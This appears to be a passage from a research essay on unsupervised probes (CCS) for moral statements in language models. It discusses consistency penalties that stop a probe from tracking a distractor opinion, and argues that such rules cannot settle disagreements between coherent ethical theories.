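CCS requires only that a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for other properties of truth, such as staying the same when a sentence is paraphrased or when someone's preferences change. Canavan and colleagues also hope that stricter consistency rules would help, but they did not test this. For moral statements, one could require a probe to give the same verdict when Maya and Tess swap places in an otherwise identical story, or to score the consequences of a general principle as true whenever it scores the principle as true.

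One such rule targets Alice directly. Researchers could write each prompt twice, once with Alice approving and once with her disapproving, and add the squared difference between the probe's two scores to the loss:

$$\left[p(x,\ \text{Alice approves}) - p(x,\ \text{Alice disapproves})\right]^2$$

A probe that follows Alice's opinion might give scores of 0.01 and 0.99, for a penalty of about 0.96, while one that ignores it has a penalty of zero. This method needs no moral labels, but researchers have to know that Alice's opinion is the distractor and be able to rewrite it. They can't do the same for an opinion that runs through the whole training text.

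The more general rules don't require anyone to identify the distractor, but they mainly exclude careless opinions, and a thoughtful character could meet all of them. Neither a consistent utilitarian nor a consistent follower of Kant would change their verdict because the question was reworded or different people were involved, yet the two disagree about kind lies. Probes for their views would satisfy the rules equally well, so choosing between them would take a moral judgment.
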